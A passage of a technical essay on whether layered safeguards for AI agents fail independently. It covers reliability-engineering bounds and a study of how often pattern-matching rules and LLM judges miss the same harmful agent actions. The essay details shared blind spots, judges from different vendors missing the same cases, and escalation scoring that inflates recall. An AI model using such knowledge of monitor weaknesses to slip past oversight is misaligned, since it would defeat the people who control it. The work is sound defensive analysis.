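Knight and Leveson published the classic test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped debug, and were told not to discuss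 the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment, so that a shared test set would not filter out shared mistakes.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on just under 1%.

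Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped as much as possible. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Program 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs that program 8 failed on, so their joint failure rate equals its upper limit, the smaller of the two programs' rates. Phi for this pair is only 0.59, the same as for the rules and monitor A, which shows why Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing phi between pairs with different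 miss rates. Other pairs were close to independent. Program 3 failed on 2,297 inputs and program 12 on 427. They failed together on one input, and independence predicts 0.98.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. These shared mistakes didn't come from copying or from an unclear specification.

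The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the students had little professional experience, and there was only one task. Knight and Leveson say the result may not carry over to other programs. The experiment gives no value of phi for a rule layer and an LLM judge, which differ far more than two Pascal programs do. It does show that very reliable components built by people working separately can fail together ten times as often as predicted.

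Redundancy still improved reliability on average in the experiment. Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed under majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Estimates that still multiply

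Forty years later, multiplication is still common in work on AI and security. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model three layers of monitoring, one for the network, one for individual computers and one for industrial equipment. They multiply miss rates to calculate that detection rises from 61.6% with one layer to 95.2% with all three. They list independence among the model's limitations and note that an attacker who gets past one layer may be well placed to get past another. Their figures imply miss rates of about 38%, 28% and 45% for the three layers. Without the independence assumption, layers with those miss rates could together detect anywhere from 72% to 100% of attacks.

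Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, concludes from the same arithmetic that a few more defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks. If each of n defences fails with probability p, an attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time leave about a 0.1% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. By the same formula, 25 such defences would keep the risk at that level against a million attempts.

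That depends on pⁿ continuing to shrink. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is of a kind that none of the 25 defences can detect. Each defence can still have an average failure rate of 43%, but about 100 of the million attempts now succeed, and adding more defences with the same blind spot won't stop them. Lohn offers the model as a starting point for intuition, and it is useful for that, but its main result is the part most sensitive to correlation.

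*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) is more careful. In its hypothetical example, an insurance company's assistant runs on a model that refuses 60% of direct prompt injections, with an input filter that stops 70% and an output filter that stops 50%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 40% × 30% × 50% = 6% of injections getting through. It then describes how this calculation can fail. A judge from the same model family as the assistant may fall for the same input, and two filters that can't read Telugu in Latin script will both let through an injection written that way.

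They also do the calculation separately for each type of attack, which removes part of the error. In the example with monitor A, multiplying within each type and then adding the results gives the exact answer, 9.0%, because the rules treat all attempts of one type alike. In practice, attempts of the same type still differ in difficulty, so some correlation remains within each type.

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, tries to correct for correlation with a formula. CivicShield is a design for protecting government chatbots with seven layers. Patil considers an attacker who escalates gradually over a conversation and has to get past four of them, with estimated bypass rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%. The product is 0.045%. To allow for correlation, Patil takes a weighted geometric average of this product and the bypass rate of the worst layer:

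combined rate = (product)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer's rate)^ρ

The weight ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for fully correlated layers. The table compares the combined rates Patil reports with those the formula gives when the worst layer's rate is 30%.

| ρ | Reported by Patil | From the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |
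| 1 | not reported | 30% |

The last layer, a human reviewer, has a bypass rate of 5%, so at most 5% of attacks can get past all four layers. The reported 8.2% is therefore impossible, and it doesn't follow from the formula either. The formula also gives impossible answers once ρ is above about 0.72. With complete correlation, it gives the worst layer's 30%, but the combined rate should equal the best layer's 5%. The formula can't produce a combined rate below the product of the layers' bypass rates, so it rules out cases like monitor B. An operator also has to guess ρ, because it is not phi or any other quantity that a test of the layers would yield.

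At low values of ρ, the formula can underestimate the leak rate, because the true rate could be as high as 5% whatever value the operator picks. The 5% figure is also doubtful. Patil justifies it by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases, but reviewers never see an attack that the other layers fail to flag. The product of the other three rates is 0.9%, twenty times the product of all four.

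Patil also gives an upper limit on the combined miss rate of two layers, based on how much information they share, but this limit can be too low. Two copies of a detector that misses 10% of attacks share all their information and always miss the same attacks, so together they still miss 10%. Patil's limit for this case is about 1.1%.

Engineers of safety-critical systems no longer accept multiplied failure rates by default. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, write that if two channels of a protection system each fail once in 1,000 demands, we can't simply claim that the pair fails once in a million. They make an exception for systems in which one channel is so simple that it may have no faults at all.

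## When a product of probabilities is a valid upper bound

The exception that Littlewood and Rushby make grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The system had two channels, separate subsystems that could each shut the reactor down. The primary channel ran about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary was hard-wired and much simpler. According to *The use of proofs in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000), the whole system was allowed to fail on one in 10 million demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down.

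Engineers could justify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the primary channel. They claimed 1 in 10,000 for the secondary channel, which they considered very pessimistic. The product of the two rates is 1 in 10 million. The engineers treated the pessimism about the secondary channel as compensation for any correlation between the channels' failures, rather than assuming the failures were independent. Littlewood objected that nobody can tell whether the pessimism is enough without knowing how strong the correlation is.

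Littlewood proposed using the probability that the secondary channel has any design faults. The channel is so simple that it may have none, and then no design fault could make it fail. If the probability that it has any is 1 in 10,000, the product is again 1 in 10 million. This version needs a much weaker independence assumption, which Littlewood and Rushby later justified.

### The proof

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it never fails, however long it runs, and imperfect if there is even one demand on which it would fail. Suppose we know the probability that A fails on a random demand and the probability that B is imperfect. The proof then has four steps:

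1. The system fails only if both channels fail. That can't happen if A works or if B is perfect, so A must fail and B must be imperfect.
2. An imperfect B may still work on this particular demand. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then P(system fails) is at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. By the chain rule, that probability equals P(B is imperfect) × P(A fails, given that B is imperfect).
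4. B's imperfection is a fact about the whole system and is the same for every demand. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this one, so the last factor is simply P(A fails).

Therefore:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Step 4 doesn't work for ordinary miss rates. If B has failed on this demand, the demand is probably hard, and A is more likely to fail on it too. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two urns. One holds every demand that could arise, and the other holds every program that B's development process could have produced. Drawing a bad program from the second urn doesn't change which demand comes out of the first.

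The second factor is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has any bug that causes misses, rather than B's miss rate. If B has a known bug that makes it miss 5% of demands, the factor is 100% and the bound is just A's failure rate. The factor is 5% only if there is a 95% chance that B has no bugs that cause misses.

### Doubt about the two numbers

In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and an assessor's uncertainties about the two may be correlated. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers were equally likely to have been careful or careless. If they were careful, A fails on 0.1% of demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they were careless, the figures are 1.9% and 9%. The averages are 1% and 5%, which multiply to 0.05%, but the average of the two products is 0.086%. The difference is the covariance between the two probabilities under the assessor's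 beliefs.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that only causes common to both channels can justify such a link, for example a misunderstood requirement or a shared part. Hard demands can't, because a proof about B covers hard and easy demands alike. They therefore set aside a probability C that a common cause exists, and assume that if it does, the system fails on every demand:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

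They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. For the common causes alone, they find even 1 in 10 million plausible, because the channels share almost no machinery and the only requirements they share are the few critical ones that the whole safety case is built around. But C must also cover any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs, so they use the larger figure.

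With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 2 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, repeats the calculation with a 0.1% chance that B is imperfect and gets 1.1 in 100,000. The tenfold reduction in that chance lowers the bound by less than half, because C now accounts for most of it.

Reliability engineers often model common causes with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If two identical pumps each fail on 1% of demands and beta is 10%, both fail from a common cause on 0.1% of demands. Each also fails independently on 0.9% of demands, which adds 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, to the chance that both fail. With a fixed beta, halving each pump's failure rate would halve the 0.1% too. C stays the same when A improves, which suits a rule layer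 and a learned monitor better because a better monitor doesn't correct a wrong label. It's also unclear which layer's failures beta should be a fraction of when the two layers are so different.

### Refinements

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a bound that doesn't require estimating how an assessor's beliefs about A and B are linked. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the chance of B being imperfect is at most 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives one failure in 10 million demands, and adding the two 5% doubts gives 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system fails at most once in 10 million demands.

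That is a statement of confidence, and the average failure probability can be much higher. With the same beliefs, the upper bound on the average is about 5%, because both 5% doubts could concern the same situation, in which A always fails and B is imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that A fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the chance that B is imperfect is at most 10%, the bound drops to about 5 in a million.

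When neither of two layers could be perfect, an assessor can still estimate the probability that they fail together no more often than independent layers would. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) derives a bound from the most pessimistic prior belief consistent with that probability. If two monitors each miss 1% of leak attempts and the assessor is 90% confident that their failures are no worse than independent, the bound is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times the plain product, and nearly all of it comes from the remaining 10% doubt. Because layers tend to miss the same attempts, an assessor would need evidence to justify a doubt even as low as 10%.

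Zhao and colleagues relax the demand for perfection. They call B quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some tiny number ε, chosen so that B will probably never fail in its working life. A reactor protection system that faces 100 demands in 50 years has a 99% chance of surviving them all if ε is 1 in 10,000. The bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × P(B is quasi-perfect) + P(A fails) × P(B is not quasi-perfect)

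The change helps because no amount of failure-free running can distinguish a perfect program from one that fails extremely rarely.

### Applying the bound to an agent

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about reactors and aircraft, so applying their result to AI agents is an inference. The monitor takes the place of A, since it is complex and certain to miss something. The program that enforces the data-flow rules takes the place of B. Either can make the system safe by stopping the message.

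Enforcement can be perfect only for a definite policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that a guardrail can enforce some policies exactly, but that nobody can promise a perfect guardrail in general. For example, a program might exactly enforce "Never send data to an address that isn't on the data's reader list", but not "Never tell a client something it shouldn't know".

The bound therefore helps only with forbidden flows, which the rules are meant to refuse. For approved flows like the Brandt email, B fails by design, so the second factor is 100% and the bound is no better than the monitor's miss rate. Sizewell B's design had a similar gap. In June 1989, a minister told the UK Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

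The first factor has to be the monitor's miss rate on all forbidden flows, including those the rules would block before the monitor saw them. The accounting firm would have to measure this rate with the rules switched off.

Attackers cause a more serious problem, because Step 4 of the proof assumes that a flaw in B doesn't change which demands arrive. That is reasonable for a reactor, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the enforcement will send attempts that exploit it. If the monitor misses 1% of ordinary forbidden flows but 40% of those that use the flaw, the product should be 40% × 5% = 2%, not 1% × 5% = 0.05%. Littlewood's original version allows for this, since an assessor can use a pessimistic value for A's failure rate given that B is imperfect. Quasi-perfection doesn't solve the problem, because an informed attacker may hit every time a flaw that only one random attempt in a million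 would hit. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which calculates the probability that an agent's action breaks a policy, has to assume that the attacker can't invalidate its failure probabilities. Without a pessimistic first factor, the product is safest to use for accidental leaks.

### What can defeat both layers at once

Littlewood and Rushby give an aviation example of a common cause. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but it had a fault that kept its commands from reaching them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Both the pumping and the warning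 failed because a computer that couldn't command the pumps still counted as healthy.

An agent's safeguards share more causes of failure than the two channels at Sizewell B. One is a wrong label. If the firm's directory still lists a former employee of Brandt as staff, the address will pass the rules' reader check, and a monitor that sees the same list is unlikely to flag it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling which tool calls an agent may make, has this limit too, because a compromised directory can supply a wrong address while the check works as designed. Once the firm knows that a kind of label is often wrong, it should count attempts involving such labels with the approved flows and keep C for errors nobody has found.

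The two layers may also rely on the same description of the action. If the program that reports a tool call leaves out the Bcc field, neither the rules nor the monitor can detect a recipient listed there. Moving the monitor outside the agent doesn't fully solve this. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that a model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

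A wrong definition of a leak is harder to detect. Suppose the firm decides that its clients' names aren't confidential, and writes both the rules and the monitor's instructions accordingly. The rules and the monitor would then both let the assistant confirm to a stranger that Brandt is a client. A test of the stack would probably use the same definition and count the reply as harmless, so its results wouldn't reveal the problem.

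### One estimate for forbidden flows

Suppose the monitor misses 1% of forbidden flows, there is a 5% chance that the enforcement is flawed, and C is 0.1%. The bound on the residual leak probability for forbidden flows is then:

0.1% + 1% × 5% = 0.15% per attempt

C is two-thirds of the total. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change | Monitor's miss rate | Chance of flawed enforcement | C | Bound |
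| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Better monitor | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.125% |
| Better-tested enforcement | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Fewer common causes | 1% | 5% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Known flaw in the enforcement | 1% | 100% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Checking labels and action descriptions helps more here than improving either layer. The 0.1% value for C is an assumption. It is a hundred times the figure Littlewood and Rushby suggest for reactors, but it may still be too low for an agent that relies on labels from busy employees.

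The 0.15% can't go into the formula for the chance of at least one leak in a year, because that formula treats attempts as independent and the enforcement is either sound or flawed for the whole year. With 500 attempts, the formula would give 1 − 0.9985⁵⁰⁰, or 53%. If C is likewise the chance of one fault that affects every attempt, a leak requires either that fault or flawed enforcement, so the chance of a leak during the year is about 5.1% and hardly rises with more attempts.

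That changes if C represents scattered errors, such as a wrong label on one file in 1,000. Each attempt then has its own 0.1% chance of hitting an error, and the chance of at least one leak in 500 attempts is about 42%. The bound per attempt is 0.15% in both cases, so a firm has to determine which kind of common cause it faces before it can estimate its yearly risk.

The bound also applies only to attempts that the rules forbid. In the earlier example with monitor A, about one of the 800 forbidden flows would leak at a rate of 0.15%, compared with 90 of the other 200 attempts.

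### What could justify the 5%

A machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence that enforcement has no flaws, but it can still be wrong or incomplete. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) ranks three ways this can happen. The greatest danger is that the formal statement doesn't express what its writers meant, followed by gaps between what the proof covers and what runs. An error in the proof checker is the least likely. For small, heavily scrutinised programs, Rushby considers it feasible to reduce the probability of each of the first two to about 1 in 10,000, and of the third to 1 in 100,000. 5% is very cautious by that standard, but most agent software is neither small nor heavily scrutinised.

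Recent proofs about agents have gaps of the kinds Rushby describes. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, has theorems checked in Lean, but only a written argument connects the Lean model to the system's definition in the paper. *Agenra* has a proved core but still relies on its compiler and content scanners working as intended. *Containment Verification* (2026) uses Dafny, another verification tool, to verify a boundary around an agent. The proof doesn't require trusting the AI model, but it assumes that the boundary policy is right and that every real-world effect passes through the boundary. The theorem in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) doesn't cover data hidden inside permitted messages.

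Any proof about the check is irrelevant if data can get around the check. *Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent together with its tools and every process it starts, so that whatever leaves has to pass through a single checking program. That program must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. *Kairos* still has to assume that the channels it controls are the only ones to the outside.

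A firm could build its 5% from these parts, with perhaps 2% for a wrongly stated policy, 2% for routes around the check and differences between the proved model and the running code, and 1% for everything else. These estimates would be judgements, not measurements, and would apply to only one version of the software, since a new tool can create a new way for data to leak.

Failure-free tests can support a bound near 5% on the chance that a program isn't quasi-perfect, but only for an assessor who already had good reason to trust the development process. Zhao and colleagues work through an example loosely based on Knight and Leveson's results. If the assessor starts out confident that at least 22% of programs made this way are perfect, the bound is still 74% after 100,000 failure-free tests. If the starting figure is 90%, a thousand tests lower the bound from 10% to 4.7%. The tests must also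 resemble real use, and an attacker can change how the program is used.

The history of similar systems could supply that reason. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops this approach for safety-critical software. Of the four flow-control systems for agents described earlier, FIDES, CaMeL, LLMbda and Tether, researchers found enforcement flaws in CaMeL and in Tether's first version, despite Tether's proofs. Four systems are too few to give a rate, and the flaws were found because people looked for them. But a firm that puts the chance of a flaw in a new system of this kind at 5% is claiming that the system is much better than that record. To make the claim credible, the firm would need a proof of the code it actually runs and a serious attempt to break the system.

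## How often rule layers and LLM judges miss the same actions

The product bound helps only with flows that the rules forbid. For other flows, the firm needs to know how often the rules and the monitor miss the same attempts, which it can learn only by running both on the same actions. Yang did this in October 2026 with one layer of pattern-matching rules and four LLM judges.

### What Yang tested

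Yang used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Their labels say that a safeguard should block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. Only the 560 harmful actions count towards the miss rates. They come from three collections:

- The tuning set has 300 actions, 129 of them harmful. Yang used it to develop the rules.
- The developer set has 630 actions, 344 of them harmful, mostly commands for building software and running cloud services. When an example exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the example, so the rules had an advantage here too.
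- The held-out set has 189 actions, 87 of them harmful, from areas the rules don't target, such as cloud identity and databases. Yang kept only examples on which a human annotator agreed with the original label, which leaves out the most debatable cases.

Many of the harmful actions aren't leaks. In the tuning set, 24 of the 129 are attempts to send data out and 21 expose credentials. Most of the others damage files, run dangerous code or change system settings.

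The 174 rules come from Yang's *AgentTrust* (May 2026). Each rule matches a pattern in an action's text, and actions that match no rule are allowed by default. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because in 126 of the 560 harmful cases it contained a word that revealed the danger. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, so the results provide little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

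For the rules and the Opus judge, whose miss rates of 13.4% and 10.5% multiply to 1.4%, the measured joint miss rate was 1.3%, or 7 of 560 actions. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%. Multiplying the two judges' rates gives 1.1%, but both missed 29 of the 560, or 5.2%, nearly five times as many. (These figures count an escalation to a person as a catch.)

Opus missed 7 of the 75 actions that the rules missed (9.3%), which is close to its overall miss rate, but it missed 29 of the 59 that Haiku missed (49%).

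### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Phi is awkward for comparing pairs of layers with different miss rates, so Yang introduced another measure, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent layers, all with the same miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For that shared miss rate, Yang uses the geometric mean g of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product:

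equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two layers whose miss rates multiply are worth exactly 2. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the joint miss rate equals the better layer's miss rate, and the measure is at its floor:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 when the layers are equally good and rises as their miss rates move apart.

At the accounting firm, the rules miss 20% of attempts, monitor A misses 9.8%, and both miss 9.0%. So g is √(0.2 × 0.098) = 0.14, and the stack is worth ln 0.09 / ln 0.14 = 1.22 layers. The floor is ln 0.098 / ln 0.14 = 1.18, so 0.18 of the 0.22 gain over one layer only reflects the gap between the two miss rates. With monitor B, the joint miss rate is 0.2% and the stack is worth 3.16 layers, which is more than 2 because the layers rarely miss the same attempts.

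Yang also rescales the measure so that the floor becomes 0 and independence becomes 1. Monitor A scores 0.05 on that scale. The table gives Yang's results when an escalation counts as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
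| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

On the rescaled measure, pairs of judges score 0.08 to 0.33, and pairs of the rules and a judge score 0.86 to 1.10. The median phi is 0.43 for the judge pairs and 0.01 for the rule-judge pairs. All six correlations between judges are statistically significant, but none of the four between the rules and a judge are.

All four judges missed the same 19 of the 560 harmful actions. Four judges with the same miss rates but independent errors would probably have had no misses in common. The rules caught 17 of the 19, leaving two that both the rules and the judges missed. The miss rate for the full stack is very uncertain because it is based on only those two actions.

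### Judges from different companies

In Yang's data, buying the second judge from another company reduces this overlap only slightly. Pairs of GPT-5.5 with an Anthropic judge are worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Anthropic judges. Yang has no record of when the GPT-5.5 verdicts were collected or with what settings, and therefore ran a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and logged every call. On the 431 harmful actions in the developer and held-out sets, the DeepSeek judge's pairs with the other judges are worth between 1.26 layers (with GPT-5.5) and 1.34, while its pair with the rules is worth 1.83.

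Other tasks show similar overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), LLM judges picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40).

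In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates that the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. This figure can't replace Yang's measure because it describes a panel that takes a majority vote, whereas a stack of safeguards lets an action through only if every layer misses it.

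Hossain and colleagues did find one combination with little overlap. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using one as a second monitor would probably block a lot of legitimate email. But it might catch more of the first monitor's misses than a second leading model would.

Yang also compares the judges' correlations with the correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 that Alotaibi and Ahmed reported in an earlier version of their study. The figures aren't comparable, because that version used different prompts to attack each defence.

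### How well the result for rules holds up

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. A small study can miss a real correlation, so Yang also ran a test that could give positive evidence of independence. It compared the odds of a judge missing an action when the rules missed it too with the odds when the rules caught it. To pass, a pair needed the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of these odds to lie between 0.5 and 2. All four pairs failed, with intervals ranging from the narrowest at 0.36 to 1.35 to the widest at 0.31 to 10.02. All four passed a looser test, which required phi to be below 0.30, but Yang discarded that test because two judges whose misses clearly overlap also passed it.

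The close match between 1.4% and 1.3% is also partly due to combining the three collections. The rules did far worse on the held-out set than on the other two, while Opus did far better. Yang's figures for each collection imply that Opus missed 1 of the 87 harmful actions in the held-out set and 58 of the 473 in the other two. The rules missed 53% of the held-out actions and about 6% of the others. If the misses were independent within each collection, both layers would miss roughly 4 of the same actions (53% of 1 plus 6% of 58), but they both missed 7.

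In Yang's own analysis, too, a modest positive correlation between the rules and the judges fits the data at least as well as independence does. Independence would give an odds ratio of 1. Across all 560 actions, the odds ratios between the rules and the four judges range from 0.72 to 2.19. After an adjustment for differences between collections, they range from 1.74 to 3.96, though none of the adjusted ratios is statistically significant. The same adjustment hardly changes the correlations between judges.

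A layer's usefulness also depends on how many harmful actions it misses on its own. The rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful held-out actions (52.9%), so they would let through about half of whatever a judge misses, even if the two layers were fully independent. The multiplication-equivalent layers measure doesn't capture this because it adjusts for how accurate the layers are. When escalations count as misses, the rules and one judge beat two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the developer set, but in only one on the held-out set. Yang had planned to make this advantage a headline result but withdrew it.

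The result is weaker still on another team's data. Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from the RedCode benchmark. Every layer missed most of them, with the rules missing 431 and the judges between 336 and 407. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19 on the rescaled measure. Pairs of the rules and a judge again scored higher, at 0.43 to 0.49, but that is only about midway between full overlap and independence. Multiplying the miss rates of the rules and a judge would therefore have given a clearly wrong estimate of how often both miss.

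Yang could not determine why judges miss the same actions either. Some actions may be hard for any safeguard to catch, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that this is enough to make separately built layers fail together. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on whether the other layers included the rules and how Yang counted escalations.

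Two studies found that difficulty explained little of why models make the same mistakes. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and attributed only 6.8% of the panel's lost accuracy to it. Hossain and colleagues measured it by how well small models did, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between leading models. Neither measure necessarily reflects what a leading model finds hard, so we don't yet know whether difficulty explains the shared mistakes. The answer matters to an operator because a different kind of judge could help if the models share a quirk, but might not if the actions are hard for everyone.

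### Does an escalation count as a catch?

The two ways of scoring escalations make little difference for most of Yang's layers, because those layers rarely escalated. Of the 560 harmful actions, the rules sent 3 to a person, the three Anthropic judges sent 2, 12 and 17, and GPT-5.5 sent 47. Yang reports that the choice of scoring method reversed five conclusions, and that in all five GPT-5.5 looked better when escalations counted as catches.

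| Result | Escalation is a catch | Escalation is a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Phi between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 catches that the Anthropic judges all miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and an Anthropic judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

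"Reversed" is too strong for some of these, since the bottom row only shows a gap getting smaller. The top row matters most to someone choosing a monitor. GPT-5.5 looks by far the best of the four judges if a person catches everything it escalates. If nobody catches the escalated actions, it looks only slightly better than Opus, which misses 10.9% in that case. A vendor that counts escalations as catches can therefore report excellent recall for a monitor that leaves the hard decisions to the customer's staff.

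### A better rule layer that added nothing

Operators usually compare safeguards by how well each performs alone. Yang tested whether standalone performance predicts how much a safeguard adds to a stack. For each of the four possible trios from a set of four judges, Yang counted how many of the trio's misses would be caught by adding either the rules or the fourth judge. When escalations counted as misses, the rules caught a total of 86 across the four trios, and the fourth judge caught 22.

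Yang then added a pack of patterns for cloud services to the rules, which lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the total stayed at 86, and the rules caught the same judge misses as before. On the held-out set, the pack caught 15 more harmful actions, all of which all four judges had already caught.

The pack also made the rules look less independent of the Sonnet judge. On the held-out set, the two together fell from 1.75 to 1.57 equivalent layers. The rules missed fewer actions with the pack, so multiplying the two miss rates predicted fewer joint misses, but the actual number stayed the same. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught 9 of the actions that the trios missed.

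*AgentTrust* (June 2026), another report by Yang, suggests why the pack helped so little. Some dangerous actions contain telltale text, such as a command that deletes the whole file system, but others are dangerous only because of where the data goes or what it contains. A command that uploads usage statistics can look just like one that uploads stolen records, so a pattern that blocks the theft also blocks the harmless upload. On the held-out set, the pack raised the rules' accuracy from 48% to 56%, compared with about 84% for the judges. The pack made no difference for database or supply-chain actions, where the danger mostly depends on such context.

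### A judge that changed during the test

Opus 4.8 judged 50 of the 112 Opus batches, although Opus 5 had been requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a log field that named the model. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in the held-out set and 32% of those in the tuning set.

Yang draws no conclusion about the cause, but a model fallback documented by Anthropic could produce this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, requests to Opus 5 may fall back to Opus 4.8 when automated checks flag possible offensive hacking. The checks cover everything the model reads, including the action a judge is evaluating. The fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool, but API customers have to opt in. However, Anthropic says users see a notice when the model switches, which doesn't fit the 36 batches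 that had no notice.

If dangerous content causes the switch, an operator could test a monitor on mild examples and then have a different model judge the real attacks. The switch doesn't explain the near-zero correlation with the rules, since phi was near zero for each model's judgments (0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8).

Miss rates can differ greatly between versions of a judge model. Yang repeated the test with fixed, mostly older versions of the Anthropic judges. When escalations count as catches, Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions in the original test, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat. But Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Collection conditions also matter, since Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions in the repeat but 48 in an older set of verdicts recorded under the same version. The overlap between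 layers was much more stable. When escalations count as misses, two judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers in the repeat, and the rules and one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. An operator should therefore measure miss rates again after any change of model, but has less reason to expect the overlap between two judges to disappear.

### What this suggests about data-flow rules

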